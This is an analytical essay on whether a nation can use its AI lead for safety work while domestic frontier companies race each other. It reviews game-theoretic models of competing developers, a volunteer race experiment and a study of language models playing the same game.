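# Can a country race safely to advanced AI while its own companies race each other?

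## The safe-racing argument and its assumption that a country acts as one developer

Frontier developers are the few companies or public bodies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The leading ones are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Many people who run or study these companies expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, within years or decades.

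Whoever builds such a system faces the problem of alignment, which is how to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Nobody is sure how to do this for systems smarter than their makers, and the work takes time. A country may fall behind a rival that carries on if it stops to do this work, but it may build something it cannot control if it hurries.

Safe racing is a proposal for the leading country to stay ahead of its rivals and use part of its lead to do safety work before it builds more capable systems. If this works, the country does not need an agreement with its rivals. But several American companies are at the frontier, and they compete with each other for customers, capital and staff. The lead belongs to these companies, so the country may not be able to use it for safety work.

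### The argument

The best-known version is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness*, the series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner starts by arguing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, probably enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI systems doing research would compress decades of military progress into a few years. In an intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, even a lead of months might be decisive.

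Safety work would compete for those same months. Aschenbrenner expects that controlling superhuman systems will raise new technical problems just when progress is fastest. A developer might have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research.

Rivals could in principle slow down together, but he calls the hope of a treaty fanciful. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that if it falls months behind, it may never catch up, and either side could break the deal with a secret crash program. He argues that the nuclear treaties of the 1980s were different because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Cheating would matter far more if both sides had disarmed to zero, and he thinks a halt on AI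 would resemble that.

The safe-racing argument then depends on the size of the United States' lead over China. A healthy lead would let the country "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right". With a lead of only two months, fear of China would push it through the intelligence explosion at full speed with no margin, whereas two years would leave room for delay. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer its adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety norms and a nonproliferation regime.

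The argument is still current. In May 2026, Anthropic claimed in *2028* that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own systems on those models' outputs). Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. But according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow on their own.

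Critics dispute several of these steps. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but argue that a rival that believed this would have reason to attack before the project was complete. They add that losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it as gravely as a foreign victory. They conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the leader would use its lead for safety at all. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. President Trump's own statements fit that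 reading. Kumari reports that he opposes calls to slow down on the grounds that the country cannot risk losing its lead, and the same reasoning would rule out giving up any of that lead for safety.

These are serious objections, but they would apply just as well if the United States had only one AI company. Katzke and Futerman's model, like the argument they criticize, treats states as the players.

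### Who can spend the lead?

A country can use its lead to make AI safer only if someone can decide to slow development down. In Aschenbrenner's essay, the United States or an alliance of democracies makes that decision. But the lead is the gap between the best American system and the best foreign one, and a company owns the best American system. Its executives decide when the next training run starts. Unless the law gives officials a say, the company can refuse their request for a delay. Even if it agrees, its competitors have not agreed to delay their own work.

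Aschenbrenner saw at least part of this difficulty. In a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "IV. The Project", he wrote that competition could push all the companies to race through the intelligence explosion and that some would abandon safety. The country might want to use some of its lead, but "Western labs will need to coordinate to do so". His answer was a government-led project, which he presented mainly as a forecast. So his version of safe racing depends on a large change in how the American industry works, a condition that the sentence about cashing in doesn't mention.

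Amodei's plan includes a milder form of the same condition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a stage at which frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some useful coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

The usual case for a long lead also contains a tension. Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies draw close, American ones will feel pressure to release models faster and test them less. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut safety because the others do or might. But the close competitor doesn't have to be foreign. A company two years ahead of its Chinese competitors and two weeks ahead of an American rival also has a reason to hurry, although the stakes of losing are different.

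The national lead is how far ahead, in time, a country's best AI system is compared with the best system of its nearest foreign rival. The domestic gap is the same measure between the country's leading company and its nearest competitor at home. The safe-racing argument relies on the national lead, but the company that would have to stop also has to worry about the domestic gap.

### An example with both gaps

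Suppose company A has the best system in its country. It leads its domestic rival B by 1.5 months and the best foreign developer, F, by 6 months. All three progress at the same speed. A concludes that it needs 4 months of safety work before it can responsibly build anything more capable.

If A stops alone for 4 months, B catches up after 1.5 months and is 2.5 months ahead by the end. The country's most advanced AI has then been developed without A's safety work. If A and B both stop for 4 months, F gains 4 months on each of them, but the country still leads by 2 months.

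| | A compared with B | A compared with F | Country's lead over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 6 months |
| After A alone stops for 4 months | 2.5 months behind | 2 months ahead | 4.5 months, held by B |
| After A and B both stop for 4 months | 1.5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 2 months |

A acting alone can therefore spend up to 1.5 months on safety work and stay in front, while the country as a whole can spend up to 6. If the work takes between 1.5 and 6 months, the country would still be ahead after A finished it, but A would have lost its lead over the other companies.

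The right-hand column shows that the country keeps more of its lead when A stops alone than when both companies stop. In that first case, an official who watched only the national lead would see it fall by a month and a half and might think the policy was going well, even though the country's most capable system would have been built without the work A thought necessary.

This could happen even if B is not reckless and sincerely believes that its precautions are good enough. Rendall and colleagues note that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then determine the outcome. B would also want to restart sooner than A because it has a smaller lead. It began only 4.5 months ahead of F, the foreign developer, so a joint stop of 5 months would put B behind F while A was still a month ahead.

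More companies make the problem worse, because companies that stop together can use only their lead over the nearest developer that has not joined them. If a third domestic company were 3 months behind A, an agreement between A and B would give them 3 months, one month less than A needs.

If the slowdown needed is longer than 6 months, domestic coordination is no longer the main constraint, because even a perfectly united country would lose its lead. This may well be the case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, while Amodei, as quoted in The Indian Express, hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that even this is too little, and that making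 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so probably an international agreement. If he is right, coordination at home cannot replace a deal with China, though it would still determine how much of its lead the country could use before it needed one.

### What the example leaves out

A lead of months helps only while the rival has to do the work itself. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, thought security at American companies was so weak that China could steal their methods or even their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). If F copied A's weights on the day A stopped, the national lead would be zero, and F could continue with less caution than A. An arrangement between A and B wouldn't prevent this unless it also improved their security.

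The assumption of equal speeds is also wrong, and correcting it mostly favors the country that wants to slow down. Chinese companies gain from following closely because they can learn from American models, adopt proven methods, and buy similar training material more cheaply. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. A stop by A and B would therefore slow F too. If F moved at half its usual speed during the 4-month stop, the country would end with a lead of 4 months instead of 2. B is already near the frontier and probably depends less on following A, so the same effect would protect A less from B.

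Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the true American edge is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this counts for more as AI systems do more of the research. But using this national ratio to measure the American lead again assumes that a country acts as one developer. Parrack lists the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States cannot. If five American companies split their country's computing power evenly and China pooled all of its own, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project.

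However, if B's systems speed up B's own research while A stands still, A loses more ground in 4 months than in the example.

Safety work does not always require A to stop development. A could continue at half speed and put the rest of its effort into alignment. B would then need 3 months to catch up and F would need 12. This doubles the time available for safety work in both races, but the country still has four times as much as the company. A could also keep developing but hold finished models back for longer tests, in which case it would lose customers before it lost capability. Sharing safety research does more to solve the domestic problem. If A publishes what it learns and B can easily apply it, it matters less which of them is in front. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons,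 because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Competing companies have a similar interest, but B must receive the result in time and be willing to accept any delay from using it.

### Possible remedies

A country that wants to use its whole lead has to make sure that B stops when A does. There are five broad ways to attempt this, listed roughly from least to most state control.

1. The companies agree among themselves to slow down or to meet common safety standards, as far as antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement, lets them.
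2. The state regulates them all, with binding rules on testing or on the pace of development, and leaves them separate and private.
3. The companies merge into one private developer, so that A has no domestic rival to fear.
4. The state directs a single project and hires the companies as contractors, much as the Pentagon hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin, an arrangement that Aschenbrenner sketched in Situational Awareness.
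5. The state takes ownership or full control of the companies, which is nationalization.

A merger, a contracted project and nationalization are all forms of consolidation, which brings a country's frontier development into one project.

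## Mathematical models of competing developers

Each of these remedies assumes that B will not voluntarily slow down when A does. Researchers can test that assumption with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and several have built models of competing AI developers. The numbers in these models are illustrative, since nobody has data on how such a race ends, but the models help identify which facts about the companies matter most.

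### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

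A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity probably comes more from lost profits and standing than from hatred.

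Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower then has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must set its own safety just below s − D, and it then expects just under s − D.

The follower accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top two teams in a race with any number of teams.

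With a lead of D = 0.1, the leader could exceed its rival's precautions by a tenth of the full range and still tie. If e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.1 whether it accepts defeat or undercuts the leader. If the leader had chosen 0.3, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of almost 0.2, compared with 0.15 for accepting defeat. If e = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. To be completely safe, the leader would need a lead of at least 0.5 when e = 0.5, or at least 0.2 when e = 0.2.

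The leader wins in all of these cases, but it still cuts safety because a rival is close enough to threaten it. So a company could stay ahead for years and still take large risks because its lead over domestic rivals is small.

A government could try to change either number in D/e. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the price of computing power and finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce very high safety, because that developer can then both win and be careful. This amounts to raising D. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong game to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such sharing should lower e, because losing would be less bad for each developer.

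### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting precautions gains a team little. They compare cases where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 0.5.

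| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Surprisingly, teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are never more dangerous than teams that know more. A team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell when a little less caution would win the race. Whether it is safer for teams to know everybody's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. Knowing everybody's is safer when μ = 1 and more dangerous when μ = 5.

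More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is in the middle row, where five teams are slightly safer than two when μ = 5. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. The bottom row is probably closest to the American industry, because companies that sell their models reveal a good deal about their capabilities. They can still keep their newest systems private, though.

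The paper recommends merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number. The bottom row gets worse with more teams because the best two are then closer together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so with μ = 1 it shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. A merger therefore helps only if it widens the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

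For example, if three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.9, the leader's advantage over the next company grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and its safety level rises to 0.8. If the lower two merge instead, and pooling their talent and computing power raises their capability to 0.85, the advantage shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. A government that approved a merger of two trailing companies to calm the race could therefore make it worse, even though fewer companies would be competing.

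### Resources, prizes and the number of companies

Real companies can move resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong's teams have a fixed capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, they put more of the pool into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

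They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. In a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives who sincerely warn about the technology keep building it.

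The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources is a good idea. More resources per firm always speed up arrival. With few firms, they can also lower the risk, because each firm has some left over for safety, but with many firms, they raise it. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

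Gan asks how much the hazard would have to fall for a lab to accept another month of delay. Labs bound by a common rule would require a reduction of 0.25 percent a month, which only compensates them for getting their money later. Three racing labs would each require 8.3 percent. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, as the other two bear the rest. Most of it arises because each month of delay would give a lab's rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

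| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are less precise than they look. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The calculation also gives every lab its own full supply of computing power, so it leaves out what a merged company might do with all the labs' chips. It suggests that the number of competitors could matter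 a great deal if takeoff is as dangerous as some forecasters think.

The two papers differ on what happens when one company slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors expect competitors to slow as well if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing themselves only if the ratio of the prize to the rest of what a lab stands to lose is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This threshold is zero for two labs, so any prize is large enough, but it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four. One company's restraint is therefore more likely to spread in an industry with fewer labs. Even so, when one of three labs cuts its research to the level that a rule for all three would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

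### Two companies that can watch and respond

In the models so far, each company makes one choice and sticks to it. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so they can punish a competitor that speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

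A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both pace along the threshold.

The simplest case is a constant hazard λ anywhere above the threshold. Income that grows at rate x, that investors discount at rate r, and that a disaster may end with hazard λ is worth 1/(r + λ − x) times its current level. Starting with both firms level on the threshold, this gives:

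- joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)), since there is no hazard
- joint racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate r cancels, leaving λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The hazard the firms avoid must therefore be at least as large as the growth they give up by slowing down together.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, r is 15 percent and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). Pacing is then worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. The table gives values in years of current profit.

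| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

The last column depends on whether a pattern of behavior is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own behavior while the other keeps to its strategy. Firms settle into a pattern only if it meets this condition, so two firms might race even if both prefer to pace.

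Below 5 percent, pacing cannot last. A firm that starts racing sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both firms were racing and earns at least as much at every date. In the first row, racing guarantees it 12.5, while pacing offers only 10. From 5 percent upward, pacing can last because each firm knows that if it races, the other will too.

But racing can also last until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent here. When both firms slow down, each loses growth from its own work but regains some because its rival stops taking its customers. A firm that slows alone loses the full 10 percent, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a larger hazard. It avoids any hazard only while the firm is ahead, because the more advanced firm determines the danger. Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 8 percent,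 they could be stuck racing at 7.7 when 10 was available, and a believable public commitment or an agreement to pace might be enough to move them. Above 10 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh show that the same three regions appear when the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, once they replace λ with a suitable average. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

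Firms that start above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 8 percent, two evenly matched firms would wait up to about 2.3 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would rather race. This suggests that a voluntary slowdown gets harder the longer companies put it off.

### Hidden progress

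Companies usually have better systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that a new system becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a delay L. A firm that starts racing can therefore go unnoticed by its competitor for a time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. The competitor will race once it notices, but it cannot undo that lead.

Pacing can survive a much longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the same illustrative numbers, the longest tolerable delay is about two months at a hazard of 5.1 percent a year, one year at 5.5 percent and eight years at 8 percent. Above the 10 percent cutoff, any delay is tolerable. The paper concludes that outside evaluators with access to internal systems could help firms to pace. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. In their model,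 a team can use the information only to work out how much safety to give up, whereas in this model a firm can also use it to catch a rival that is speeding up.

This model offers only limited comfort. Both cutoffs rise in proportion to α and β, so if development raised and lowered profits five times as fast as in the example, pacing would need a hazard of 25 percent a year. The model also assumes that the firms agree on where the safety threshold is, and that it rises whatever they do. Rendall and colleagues argue that responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. That would undermine the assumption of agreement, since a firm that thinks the threshold is higher will look to its competitor like one that is racing. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and the paper presenting the model notes that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared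 about everyone else.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

If companies cannot restrain each other, the state might restrain them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when that would be an improvement. In its model, some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Players adopt whichever behavior has been most successful. Unsafe players develop v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained.

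In a short race, the final prize far outweighs anything a player earns along the way. Suppose a player who takes the whole prize at the safe pace earns 1 per unit of time. Two safe players then get 1/2 each. Two unsafe players finish v times as fast, but each loses its share with probability p, so each gets (1 − p)v/2 on average. Both players are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/v.

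Players will not necessarily choose safety, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize and gets (1 − p)v, while the safe player gets nothing. If a player is equally likely to meet either kind, safety has the higher expected payoff only if 1/2 + 0 is more than (1 − p)v/2 + (1 − p)v, which means p must be above 1 − 1/(3v).

In Han and colleagues' model, if cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, developers choose safety without regulation when the chance of disaster is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off safe but drift into unsafe development, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, forcing them to be safe makes them worse off because it delays benefits that are worth the risk. When the race is very long, the gains along the way matter more than the final prize. Safe developers then do well if the risk of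 disaster or of getting caught is high enough, and in some conditions Han and colleagues would even encourage risk-taking.

The warning against regulating everything makes sense for ordinary technology. But welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers, which excludes people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable by this measure because the developers come out ahead on average. The result still holds when a disaster hurts all the competitors, but an AI that its makers cannot control could hurt everyone else too. Counting those losses would justify regulation at a much lower risk.

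### Why the models disagree about racing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut safety whenever the gap between them is small compared with their enmity, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equally selfish firms can keep to a slow pace indefinitely. All three models include a disaster that hurts every competitor, so whether companies fear one does not explain the different conclusions.

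The models differ mainly in whether a competitor can respond in time. Armstrong's teams choose once and Gan's labs keep the same research share throughout, so nobody can punish a company that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to race for the rest of the game.

A chance to respond is not enough to deter unsafe behavior if the race has a finish line. Han and colleagues' third kind of player punishes unsafe behavior much as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, but adding it to a short race changes almost nothing, because an unsafe player gets ahead at the first step and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so a small lead brings somewhat higher profits instead of total victory.

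The safe-racing argument has a problem because a main reason for racing China also makes it harder for companies to restrain each other. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive. If the same is true between companies, the first to get there could win for good, and the threat that rivals will race later won't do much to hold companies back. If superintelligence is more like an ordinary product, where being second is still profitable, companies have a better chance of restraining each other, but the case for racing China is also weaker.

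The disagreement is also partly about how large the hazard is compared with the growth firms would give up by pacing. Even Fudenberg and Koh's firms race when the hazard is comparatively low. The companies' beliefs about risk therefore matter as much as the true risk, and an optimistic executive may race when a worried one in the same position would pace.

### Adding a foreign pursuer

Unlike the two-gap example, none of these models includes both a close domestic rival and a more distant foreign one. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they don't combine the two races. Gan models domestic labs without foreign rivals.

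The Armstrong model extends easily to several rivals, each with its own gap D behind the leader and its own enmity e. The leader has to be unsafe enough to discourage all of them, so its safety level is the smallest of their values of D/e. If a domestic rival is 0.1 behind with e = 0.2, it allows a safety level of 0.5. A foreign rival 0.4 behind with e = 0.5 allows 0.8, so the domestic rival is the constraint, and merging with it raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the foreign rival considers an American victory as bad as a disaster, with e = 1, it allows only 0.4. The foreign rival is then the constraint, despite being four times as far behind, and the merger doesn't raise the leader's safety level. In this model, whether consolidation at home makes AI safer depends on both how far behind the foreign rival is and how much it fears losing.

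In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a foreign developer that always races would put a time limit on pacing. If two American firms advance at half speed and the foreign developer is six months behind at full speed, it catches up in a year. After that it sets the frontier, so the American firms no longer avoid any danger by going slowly. The time limit also makes it harder for the firms to deter each other from racing before then, because a firm that breaks away shortly before the year ends gives its competitor no time to notice and respond. Since both know this, each has a reason to break away a little earlier, and then earlier still. This problem would largely disappear if progress were fully visible, because the competitor could respond at once. A foreign pursuer therefore probably makes transparency between domestic companies more important.

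A national lead also limits what a domestic rule can achieve. In Gan's figures, the common rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent needs a takeoff of 69 months, more than four years longer than the race. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance falls only to 47 percent. That is still a large improvement for a one-year delay, but it is 28 percentage points rather than the 69 achieved without the limit.

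In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a foreign follower that starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, the drafting effect that ChinaTalk described. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so catching up takes longer than six months. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so these figures aren't independent evidence. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

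A policy that works well at home may backfire when another country is trying to catch up. In Gan's model of domestic labs, the labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. But the findings would also reach foreign developers. Gan also finds that a monthly ceiling on risk, which makes the leading country's own AI safer, can raise the chance of a catastrophe worldwide if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

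## Experiments, war games and expert surveys

The formal models show what companies would do if they consistently pursued their own payoffs. The people who run companies may be more cautious or more competitive than that. Researchers have looked for evidence by paying volunteers to act out a race, giving the same game to AI systems, running war games and surveying experts.

### A race between two volunteers

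For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

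A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

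At the end, only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the 60 percent cap, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn from two simple strategies, and then what the participants did from the second round onward.

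| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against an always safe player | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against an always unsafe player | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Participants' unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

With the 10 percent cap, two players did slightly better if both were always unsafe, so they had little reason to be safe. With the higher caps, they did much better if both were safe. But in a nine-round race, a player could beat a safe opponent with a single unsafe choice, which would put the player half a step ahead and win the whole prize instead of half. Even with the 90 percent cap, the player's risk would be only 10 percent, and the player could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

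People chose unsafe development more than half the time at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap, but they found no difference. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate lottery task were no more likely to choose unsafe development in the race. Unsafe choices were somewhat more common with the 10 percent cap, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with the 60 percent cap. The difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant once they adjust for nationality and other traits.

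The competitor's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the competitor had done so in the previous round, or 2.7 times if both had. This suggests that people match their rivals, roughly as Fudenberg and Koh's firms must for pacing to last. Matching could help a company that slows down as well as one that speeds up. However, the researchers found this pattern after looking at the data. The link is also about half as strong, and just short of statistical significance, in a model that lets each pair have its own general tendency.

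The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely statistically significant, and it disappears if the analysis leaves out how each player began. By contrast, after a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

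### What the laboratory race leaves out

The biggest difference between this game and real AI development is that the risk in the game was private. A player who stayed safe couldn't suffer a setback, however reckless the competitor was, and a player could also escape the risk by losing. A catastrophe caused by an uncontrollable AI would hit careful and careless companies alike.

This could bias the results in either direction. A company that slows down alone gets less protection when the risk is shared, which would make real companies less cautious than the players. But each company would also have a reason to care about its rival's safety, which the players lacked, so it would have more to gain from an agreement. Extending the setback to both players would hardly test this, because a player who had always been safe and lost the race had only about 5 units left to lose. A better experiment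 would put at risk something valuable that players owned before the race began.

The experiment also didn't test how people play without a competitor. Unsafe choices paid more in every round, whatever the other player did, so some people might have chosen them even with nobody to race. The results therefore can't show how much safer a single merged company would be.

The stakes were small too, with a maximum bonus of £5 for about 20 minutes' work. Executives have investors, staff, regulators and reputations to think about, and they can talk to their competitors. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary people will often take a large personal risk to win a race, and that making the risk larger doesn't reliably stop them.

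### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so it extends their experiment and is not an independent check.

Seven AI models played two-company races, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The share of unsafe choices therefore varied widely between players who faced the same incentives.

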